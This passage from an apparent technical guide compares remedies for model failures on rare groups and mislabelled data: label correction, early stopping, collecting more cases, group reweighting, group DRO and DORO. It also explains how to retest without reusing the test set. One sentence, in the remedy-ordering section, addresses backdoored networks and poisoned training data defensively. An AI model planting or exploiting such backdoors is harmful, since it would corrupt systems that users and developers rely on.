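With squared loss, gradient descent converges to (1, −1, 0) for any positive example weights, which affect only the speed. With a learning rate of 0.1, the parameters after 20 steps are about (0.85, −0.18, 0) if the first example has 90% of the weight and (0.64, −0.64, 0) if the weights are equal. After 1,000 steps, both runs have reached (1, −1, 0).

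Zhai extends the result to very wide neural networks under certain conditions, including weights that settle at positive values. This covers fixed reweighting, and also group DRO when its weights settle in this way. Group DRO repeatedly raises the weight of the group with the highest loss:

new weight of group k ∝ old weight × e^(νR_k),

where R_k is the group's average loss and ν sets how fast the weights change. In a small test with five pictures of the digit 0 and one of the digit 1, ERM, fixed reweighting and group DRO all reached the same linear model. They differed only when regularisation was strong enough to stop the training loss from reaching zero.

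A developer who reweights should therefore also use strong regularisation or stop training early. Correcting labels or adding examples doesn't have this limitation, because it changes the solution that training converges to.

### Comparing the remedies

The ten-example batch shows how differently the remedies treat a wrong label.

| Remedy | Effect on the mislabelled example | What the developer needs |
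|---|---|---|
| Correcting labels | Its loss falls from 3.0 to about 0.05 | People who can judge the right label |
| Early stopping | The model may not have fitted it yet | A validation set with verified labels |
| Collecting rare cases | Its share of the data falls | Access to the rare group |
| Equal weight for two known groups of seven and three | Its weight is 7% in the larger group and 17% in the smaller | Group labels for the training data |
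| CVaR-DORO | Its weight is 0% if it has the highest loss, but can be over 50% if a rare case does | Group labels for a validation set |

**Correcting labels** is the only remedy that turns a harmful example into a useful one. If nobody can determine the right label, deleting the example is usually the next best choice.

**Early stopping** takes little extra compute because developers can save copies of the model during a single training run. The 2026 experiments described earlier suggest that it often limits memorisation of wrong labels, but on the arithmetic tasks it would have prevented useful learning.

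Collecting more rare cases adds information that reweighting can't. Giving 50 rare cases ten times their normal weight makes them count as much as 500, but if three of the 50 labels are wrong, those errors also count ten times as much. With 450 new cases instead, each label keeps its normal weight, so a single error matters less, and the training data covers more of the variety within the group. The size of the gain depends on the task, and the new cases have to resemble those the model will be used on.

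**Group-based reweighting** has mixed results. It greatly improved worst-group accuracy in Kumar's 2026 test on Waterbirds, but the gain is likely to be smaller on most data because Waterbirds has an unusually strong link between background and label. Zhai's thesis cites a large comparison in which reweighting was no better than ERM on most real datasets. The researchers who ran that comparison suspected that earlier studies had not tuned ERM properly. Zhai adds that balancing classes usually makes a model more accurate on small classes but less accurate on average.

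These results show that a well-tuned ERM model is the right baseline, and that reweighting is most promising when the developer knows which group is failing and has reliable labels for it. They cannot show which remedy is best overall because they come from different tasks.

### The order in which to try them

The following order starts with the steps that are least likely to make errors in the data worse:

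1. Verify the labels in the validation set, then review the training examples with the highest losses and a random sample from each rare group. Correct the errors.
2. Retrain with ERM, tune it properly, and use the validation set to choose the regularisation and stopping point.
3. If a group still does badly, collect more examples from it. If the right answers themselves have changed, the new labels must come from after the change, because no weighting of old labels can supply the new answers.
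4. If collecting enough data is too expensive and the groups are known, reweight them and use strong regularisation or early stopping. Check the calibration afterwards, because the model has learned from an artificial mix of cases.
5. If the groups in the training data are unknown, try DORO with several small values of ε and a validation set that has group labels.

Li and colleagues' method is a better choice than DORO for a linear model whose training data may have been deliberately manipulated. If a neural network has a suspected backdoor, the developer should find and remove the source of the poisoned data before retraining, because giving extra weight to the wrong examples could strengthen the backdoor.

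### Retesting without reusing the test set

If a developer chooses a remedy by studying a model's failures on a test set, a higher score on that set is weak evidence that the remedy works. The developer should therefore split the labelled data from the new distribution before starting, with one part for development and one for a final test, again keeping all examples from one source in the same part.

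The final test matters most for small groups. Suppose 20 retrained models are all 60% accurate on a rare group, and the development data contains 50 cases from it. If the models' errors were independent, the best of them would score about 73% on those cases by luck. Models trained on similar data tend to make the same errors, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

The developer should use the final test only once, to compare the original model with the one retrained version chosen during development, and should run both on the same examples. If retraining corrects the model's answers on 20% of rare cases and turns correct answers into wrong ones on another 10%, the test needs about 230 rare cases for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The developer should also compare the two models on the original distribution and on a shift not used in development, since a fix for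 one shift can make a model worse under another.

If the developer uses the results of a failed final test to improve the model, the test data becomes development data, and the next version needs new test data. For a model already in use, the developer can get this data by labelling a small random sample of new cases each month.
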